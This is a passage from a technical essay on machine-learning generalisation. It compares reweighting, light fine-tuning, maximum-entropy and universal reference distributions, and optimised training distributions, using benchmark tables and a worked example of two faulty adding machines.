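Estimating probabilities is much harder for photographs or text. Loukas and colleagues fitted a density model to the internal features of a pretrained network, so their weights are meant to make the data uniform over those features, not over the original inputs. They tried several variants, some of which first reduced the number of features or estimated a separate density for each label. The table compares ordinary training with the best variant on data from outside the training distribution. All scores are percentages except PovertyMap's.

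| Data set | Score | Ordinary training | Best reweighted variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, animals photographed by new cameras | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 35.5 |
| PovertyMap, wealth estimates for new countries | Correlation, worst subgroup | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| CivilComments, toxic online comments | Accuracy, worst group | 56.0 | 69.4 |
| FMoW, satellite images from later years | Accuracy, worst region | 32.3 | 33.7 |
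| Amazon, reviews by new reviewers | Accuracy, 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Py150, code completion | Accuracy on class and method names | 67.9 | 67.2 |

The clearest gain is in macro F1 on iWildCam. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms for each species, and gives rare species the same weight as common ones. Balancing the labels alone lowered the score to 26.2, so label balance doesn't explain the improvement. Loukas and colleagues also report higher plain accuracy on new cameras, but for all four reweighted variants, the listed accuracies on new cameras are identical to those on familiar ones. This looks like a copying error, so the F1 scores are more reliable evidence.

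On CivilComments, by contrast, balancing the labels alone gave 69.2, so estimating the input density added almost nothing. The differences on PovertyMap are smaller than the variation between runs. Loukas and colleagues explain that many of the PovertyMap test images lie outside the domain of the training data. They report that the density model fitted poorly on the last four data sets in the table.

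### Light fine-tuning

The other remedy, for pretrained models, is to change the weights as little as possible when fine-tuning on non-uniform data, in the hope that the model keeps what it learned from broader data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues had already found some support for this idea in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Fine-tuning all the weights gives better accuracy on the training distribution than training only the last layer, but it can give worse accuracy elsewhere when the pretrained features are good and the distribution shift is large.

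Loukas and colleagues offer a theorem in support. Let $P$ be a probability distribution over functions before fine-tuning and $Q$ the one afterwards. If $P$ gives every label the same probability on every input, the expected risk of a function from $Q$ is, under any test distribution, at most

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\big[\hat R(h)\big]+2\sum_h|Q(h)-P(h)|,$$

where $\hat R(h)$ is the training error. A small change in the distribution over functions therefore keeps the test risk close to the training error.

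This bound never gets below chance. With two labels, a function drawn from $P$ has an expected training error of ½. Moving from $P$ to $Q$ can lower this error by at most half the sum in the formula, but the bound adds twice the sum. So the better the model fits the training data, the worse the guarantee becomes. The theorem describes a model that starts with no information about the task, while the practical case for light fine-tuning is that a pretrained model has already learned something useful.

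Loukas and colleagues tested both remedies together on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two colours. The colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time during training, but only 10% of the time in the hardest test. Ordinary training scored 10.0% on this test, the same as a model that follows colour alone. Reweighting alone reached at most 10.8%. Choosing the model settings that kept the weights closest to their starting point, rather than those with the lowest validation error, gave 11.0%. The best combination of the two reached 37.0% (± 10.7 points), which is still worse than guessing.

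One wouldn't expect reweighting to solve this task. In the standard version of the data set, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape matches the label only 75% of the time. When shape and colour disagree, colour predicts the label better in training, and giving an image more weight doesn't change that. Loukas and colleagues treat the task as covariate shift, but the probability of each label for a given image changes between training and testing, and no distribution over the inputs can correct for this.

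## Which space to be uniform over, and rival reference distributions

When Loukas and colleagues reweighted photographs and text, they aimed for uniformity over the features of a pretrained network rather than over pixels or characters. Every uniform reference distribution requires choosing a space. This choice is easy to overlook with strings of bits, but even the copied strings are uniform if each is described by its first ten bits. In that space of 1,024 inputs, the rule $x_{11}x_{12}x_{13}$ is correct on every input, so a learner that returns it has learned the target.

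### Most raw inputs are noise

Handwritten digits are often stored as greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 shades. There are $2^{6272}$ such images, and a uniformly random one looks like television static. A digit drawn in the central 20 × 20 pixels leaves a border of 384 pixels, and the probability that a random image has all of these in the darker half of the scale is $2^{-384}$, or about $10^{-116}$. If the correct label for static is "no digit", a program that gives this label to every image has a uniform risk of almost zero. If static has no correct label, the uniform risk is undefined.

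Text has the same problem. Belrose and colleagues studied the Pile, a large text collection for training language models. Tokens drawn independently with the Pile's frequencies have an entropy of 2.89 bits per byte, compared with 8 for uniformly random bytes. The entropy gap for 1,000 bytes is therefore about 5,110 bits, and it is even larger for real text, where word order also matters. With a gap of 5,110 bits, a uniform score guarantees nothing unless the error is below $2^{-5110}$.

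The best reply is that some tasks have no noise. Every string of 20 bits has a parity and every pair of numbers has a sum, however random the digits look. Where most inputs are noise, a defender of uniform testing can argue that the space is too large and propose a uniform distribution over a smaller one, such as images of recognisable digits. But someone has to define that smaller space, and the test result may depend on the definition.

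### Uniform in one variable, uneven in another

Suppose the inputs are squares with a side $x$ between 0 and 1. If $x$ is uniform, the area $y=x^2$ is not, because

$$\Pr[y\le t]=\Pr[x\le\sqrt t\,]=\sqrt t ,$$

so half of the squares have an area below ¼. A function that is wrong on exactly these squares has a risk of 50% when the side is uniform and 25% when the area is.

Entropy can't decide between the two. For a continuous variable with density $p$, the usual formula is the *differential entropy*, $-\int p(x)\ln p(x)\,dx$. A uniform side has density 1 and a differential entropy of 0. The areas of the same squares have density $1/(2\sqrt y)$ and a differential entropy of

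$$\mathbb E\big[\ln(2\sqrt y)\big]=\ln 2+\mathbb E[\ln x]=\ln 2-1\approx-0.31\text{ nats}.$$

On the interval from 0 to 1, the maximum differential entropy is 0, and only the uniform distribution reaches it. A distribution that is uniform over the side of a square is not uniform over its area, so maximising entropy over the side and over the area gives different distributions for the same squares. Measuring the side in centimetres instead of metres also adds $\ln 100\approx4.6$ nats to its entropy.

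The remedy is to measure entropy relative to a *base measure*, a second density $m$ on the same space:

$$H_m(p)=-\int p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx .$$

A change of variable multiplies $p$ and $m$ by the same factor, so their ratio and the integral stay the same. However, if $m$ is a probability density and there are no further constraints, $H_m$ is highest when $p=m$. The maximum-entropy distribution is then the base measure, so choosing $m$ means choosing the reference distribution. The formula for finite spaces also involves such a choice, because it gives every listed input the same weight.

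Symmetry sometimes justifies a particular base measure. On the Boolean cube, only the uniform distribution stays the same no matter which bits are flipped, so someone who thinks such flips shouldn't matter has a reason to use it. The side lengths of squares have no comparable symmetry.

The choice also matters less for functions with few errors, and not at all for functions with none. Drawing the area uniformly makes any side at most twice as likely as drawing the side uniformly, so an error of 1% with uniform sides means at most 2% with uniform areas. The error can grow more in the other direction. A function that is wrong on exactly the squares with a side below 0.1 has an error of 1% with uniform areas and 10% with uniform sides.

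### Maximum entropy with some statistics fixed

Another way to avoid noise is to keep the raw space, fix some facts about natural inputs, and maximise entropy subject to those facts. If all one knows about a pixel with values between 0 and 1 is its mean, the result is the density

$$p(x)=\frac{b\,e^{b(1-x)}}{e^b-1},$$

where $b$ depends on the mean. At a mean of ½, this becomes the uniform distribution. If one fixes the means and covariances of all pixels and lets their values range over all real numbers, the result is a normal distribution.

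Belrose and colleagues generated such images separately for each class and used them to test networks that were training on real photographs. Accuracy peaked first on images that matched only the means, then later and at a higher level on images that also matched the covariances. By the end of training, after 65,536 steps, accuracy on both had fallen, often to below the 10% that guessing gives with ten classes. On some data sets, some networks were at first more accurate on images with independent random pixels than on real ones.

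A related experiment changed the means and covariances of real CIFAR-10 images to match those of another class. After 1,024 training steps, a ConvNeXt network assigned over 40% of the changed images to that other class.

Whether the later decline in accuracy is a failure depends on what the generated images look like. With the first two kinds of statistics fixed, artificial handwritten digits are clearly recognisable, and accuracy on them hardly declined. Artificial CIFAR-10 images look nothing like their classes. One is labelled a frog only because its statistics came from frog images, so a fully trained network that classifies it differently may have learned more about frogs. This reference distribution is therefore reasonable for digits but not for photographs.

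Fixing more statistics makes the images more realistic but quickly becomes impractical. A 32 × 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, which gives about 29 billion third-order statistics. Belrose and colleagues tried to match these with a thousand images, or about three million adjustable numbers, and didn't succeed. If one could fix every statistic, only the natural distribution would remain. The choice of statistics can therefore move the reference distribution from uniform noise to the data one already has.

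For text, the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single tokens and of neighbouring pairs. The maximum-entropy texts with the right pair frequencies have an entropy of 2.04 bits per byte. Belrose and colleagues tested the Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on texts matching the single-token frequencies and on texts matching the pair frequencies. The loss reached a low point after 64 to 256 training steps, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. They think it fell again because the models had learned to infer a text's statistics from its earlier part. In the largest model, the loss did begin to decrease from earlier to later tokens at about the same stage of training. Smaller models later got worse again.

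### Uniform over meaningful factors

A designer can also write a program that generates inputs from a few factors, such as a digit's identity, slant and stroke width, and draw each factor uniformly. This avoids the static, but the designer has to know which factors matter and how to measure them. The choice of factors can affect generalisation. In the logic puzzles, rule-first and label-first sampling randomised different factors, and success on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to the other.

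Guerra, Nelsen and Yang (2025), in *Learning Where to Learn*, use a factor of this kind in an example from electrical impedance tomography, which infers the conductivity inside an object by applying patterns of voltage to its edge and measuring the resulting currents. The voltage patterns in their test are waves whose frequency $\omega$ is uniform between $\pi/2$ and $7\pi$. Waves longer than 2 units have frequencies below $\pi$, so they make up 7.7% of the test. If the wavelength $2\pi/\omega$ were uniform over the corresponding range instead, they would make up 54%.

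The choice of reference distribution affects how models rank. Guerra and colleagues trained two network designs on a narrow band of frequencies, from $5\pi$ to $5.5\pi$, and both did about equally well on that band. Over the full range, the design that receives both the voltages and the currents had about half the error of the one that receives only the currents. If the test wavelengths were drawn uniformly, this ratio could be quite different, because over half of the test would be long waves.

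### The universal distribution

One can also be uniform over programs that *generate* inputs. Imagine running a computer on a program that consists of fair coin tosses, and using the output as a test input. Outputs with short programs come up often. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) describes this as a uniform distribution "piped through" a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. (The uniform distributions over programs in earlier sections were priors over target functions, whereas these programs output the inputs.)

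Let $K(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. The *universal distribution* is

$$\mathbf m(x)=2^{-K(x)} .$$

The condition on the language ensures that these probabilities add up to at most 1. A string of a million zeros has a short program and so a fairly high probability. Most strings of a million bits have no program much shorter than themselves, so their probability is around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* presents $\mathbf m$ as a way to account for maximal ignorance. Ignorance is also the usual justification for the uniform distribution, which gives the string of zeros the same probability as any other string of that length.

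The important property of $\mathbf m$ is that it *dominates* every computable distribution $P$, meaning that $\mathbf m(x)$ is never less than a fixed fraction of $P(x)$. To see why, suppose that a program of $K(P)$ bits computes $P$. A standard coding method then uses $P$ to give each $x$ a codeword of about $\log_2\frac1{P(x)}$ bits. The program for $P$, the codeword and a fixed decoder together form a program that outputs $x$, so

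$$K(x)\le K(P)+\log_2\frac1{P(x)}+c,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \mathbf m(x)\ge 2^{-K(P)-c}\,P(x),$$

where the constant $c$ doesn't depend on $x$ or $P$. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* states the result for a still larger family, which includes every distribution with computable parameters that anyone has ever named.

This resembles the earlier repair of mixing 1% uniform strings into the training data, which kept the density ratio at 100 or less. The universal distribution mixes in every computable distribution at once, each with a share of at least $2^{-K(P)-c}$. The density-ratio bound then gives

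$$R_P(h)\le 2^{K(P)+c}\,R_{\mathbf m}(h).$$

Li and Vitányi (1989) based a theory of learning on this idea in *A Theory of Learning Simple Concepts under Simple Distributions*. If a learner can reach any required error under $\mathbf m$ from examples drawn from $\mathbf m$, it can also reach any required error under every computable test distribution by aiming for an error under $\mathbf m$ that is smaller by the factor in the bound. The examples must still come from $\mathbf m$, so the theory doesn't help a learner that has only copied strings.

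For long inputs, this guarantee can be much better than the one from a uniform score. For copied strings of 10,000 bits, the entropy gap is 5,000 bits, so the uniform error must be below $2^{-5000}$ to rule out complete failure on them. For $\mathbf m$, the limit depends on the length of a program that describes the copying, and this length hardly grows with the string. But if that program and the constant come to 100 bits, the error under $\mathbf m$ must still be below $10^{-30}$. The limit would be far lower for photographs, because a program that describes their distribution would be far longer. In practice, the guarantee is useful mainly for learners that can find the target exactly.

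The universal distribution depends less on how things are described than entropy does. Describing a square by its area instead of its side adds only a short conversion program to the program length, and changing the programming language adds at most the length of a translator. Either change multiplies probabilities by a limited factor, though with a 1,000-bit translator that factor can be as large as $2^{1000}$.

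No program can compute $K$. If one could, a short program could use it to search for the first string with $K(x)$ above a million, and print it. That string would then have a short program, which contradicts its $K(x)$ being above a million. Running all programs for longer gives better lower bounds on $\mathbf m(x)$, but there is no general way to tell how close they are.

A computable substitute can't dominate every computable distribution either. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* proves this for distributions over infinite sequences, and a short argument shows it for finite strings. For each length $n$, the string to which the substitute gives the lowest probability has probability at most $2^{-n}$. A new distribution that gives each of these strings probability $\frac1{n(n+1)}$ is computable, but its ratio to the substitute on them is at least $2^n/(n(n+1))$,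 which grows without limit and exceeds $10^{26}$ at 100 bits. Limiting the running time of the programs gives a substitute that dominates only distributions that are feasible to compute, a restriction similar to samplability.

### A known family of test distributions

A developer who knows roughly where a model will work can write down the likely test distributions and give each a weight. With $Q$ for the resulting probability distribution over test distributions, Guerra and colleagues judge a learned function $h$ by its average error:

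$$\mathcal E_Q(h)=\mathbb E_{D\sim Q}\,\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\,\|h(x)-f(x)\|^2 .$$

The two averages combine into one, so this is the risk under a single reference distribution, the weighted average of the family. Unlike the worst-case standard of Loukas and colleagues, it allows a model to fail badly on a member of the family that has little weight.

Guerra and colleagues then look for the training distribution whose best-fitting function has the lowest $\mathcal E_Q$. They assume they can get the correct output for any input they choose, which is realistic when a physics simulation supplies the outputs. With unlimited data and a free choice of distribution, the solution is to train on the averaged test distribution, because the best fit to it minimises $\mathcal E_Q$ by definition. The search is useful when the training distribution must have a simple form or when data are scarce.

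In one set of experiments, the training inputs came from a normal distribution with a fixed centre, and gradient descent adjusted its spread and correlations. The family consisted of ten normal distributions with different centres and shapes. The learner was a kernel method, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training inputs. The table shows the learner's error on the family after training on 16,384 points, for several standard test functions. An error of 1 is no better than always predicting 0.

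| Function | Number of inputs | Standard normal training | Optimised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishigami | 3 | 0.980 | 0.872 |
| Sobol G | 2 | 0.688 | 0.016 |
| Friedman 1 | 5 | 0.754 | 0.144 |
| Friedman 1 | 8 | 0.919 | 0.442 |
| Friedman 2 | 4 | 0.892 | 0.104 |
| Friedman 2 | 5 | 0.902 | 0.320 |

The gains range from a factor of 43 to almost nothing, but the standard normal distribution is a weak baseline. For functions of five inputs, the procedure that generated the test distributions gives them, on average, six times as much variance in every direction, so some of the improvement may come from training on a wider range. The search also needs its own labelled points, about 25,000 for a run of 100 steps at 250 points each, and Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are more modest when these points are counted.

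For neural networks, they minimise an upper bound instead. Let $W$ be the *Wasserstein distance* between the training distribution $D'$ and a test distribution $D$, which is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one into the other. If $f$ and $h$ change by at most $L_f$ and $L_h$ per unit of distance, then

$$\mathbb E_{D}\|h-f\|\le\mathbb E_{D'}\|h-f\|+(L_f+L_h)\,W .$$

This bound can be useful even when the two distributions don't overlap at all, where density ratios are infinite. It works best for functions that change slowly and is useless for parities, because flipping one bit can change a parity's output from 1 to −1. Turning copied strings into uniform ones takes five flips on average, so the bound allows an average difference of 20 between two functions that can never differ by more than 2.

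Their algorithm alternates between fitting the model and moving the training distribution. It reduced the error on the test family in two physical problems, electrical conduction and flow through porous material. The bound depends on how one measures distance between inputs, so the choice of description matters here too, although it doesn't affect $\mathcal E_Q$ itself.

According to Yang's *Training Distribution Optimization in the Space of Probability Measures*, the best training distribution depends on the model class, the error measure and the target. This doesn't contradict the theorem that favours uniform training, because that theorem assumes the learner reaches the same error on any training distribution.

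The developer often has only a small sample from the test conditions. *Adaptive Training Distributions with Scalable Online Bilevel Optimization* (2023) uses such a sample to choose a training distribution over a large general data set, in language modelling, translation and image tasks. It reports that methods of this type do not properly reward diversity among the examples they select, so the training data could become concentrated again.

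### Two faulty adding machines

Addition shows how much these choices can matter. Suppose the inputs are pairs of numbers with 20 places each, where shorter numbers start with zeros. Correct addition passes every test, so consider two programs that make mistakes:

- The *short-carry adder* is wrong whenever a carry has to pass through ten or more places in a row, as in 99,999,999,999 + 1.
- The *large-number adder* is wrong whenever both numbers are below ten billion. (The fault is artificial, but the models that Zhao and colleagues trained on four-letter strings also failed on shorter ones.)

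On uniform pairs, the two digits in a place have a 45% chance of adding up to at least 10, which starts a carry, and a 10% chance of adding up to 9, which passes on any incoming carry. A carry that passes through ten places can start at any of the last ten places, so the short-carry adder has an error rate of about $10\times0.45\times10^{-10}$, or one in 2.2 billion. A tester would need nearly seven billion random sums for a 95% chance of finding a mistake. The large-number adder errs even less often, because only one pair in $10^{20}$ has both numbers below ten billion.

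| Reference distribution | Error of the short-carry adder | Error of the large-number adder |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all pairs | 1 in 2.2 billion | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Uniform over the length of each number, then random digits | Less than 1 in 2.2 billion | 25% |
| Uniform over the longest distance a carry travels (0 to 19 places), otherwise random | 50% | Practically 0 |
| Maximum entropy with the digit frequencies of random three-digit sums | 0 | 100% |
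| Universal | Not computable | Not computable |
| Known family, such as a shop's sums of up to six digits | 0 | 100% |

The two factor-based tests lead to opposite conclusions. A designer who tests by length finds the fault in the large-number adder, while one who tests by carries finds the fault in the short-carry adder. To think of testing carries, a designer has to understand addition well enough to know that long carries are difficult. That may not be possible for a task that nobody fully understands.

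The maximum-entropy test misses the same cases as the data it is based on. In random three-digit sums, the first 17 places are always zero, so fixing the digit frequencies keeps them at zero and no long carry can occur. For the shop's purposes, the short-carry adder has learned addition, as long as no one enters larger numbers.

Testing under the universal distribution would expose both faults, at least with a strict enough tolerance. The sum 99…99 + 1 has a short description however many nines it contains, and so do many sums of small numbers. Suppose the adders work on $n$ places instead of 20, with faults that begin at $n/2$ places. As $n$ grows, their error rates under the uniform distribution shrink exponentially, but their error rates under the universal distribution, restricted to sums of that size, stay above a fixed level. Nobody can draw test inputs from the universal distribution,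 but a tester can add simple patterns to a random test by hand, such as rows of nines or zeros, repeated digits and very small numbers. Programmers do something similar when they test edge cases, though they can only include the patterns they think of.
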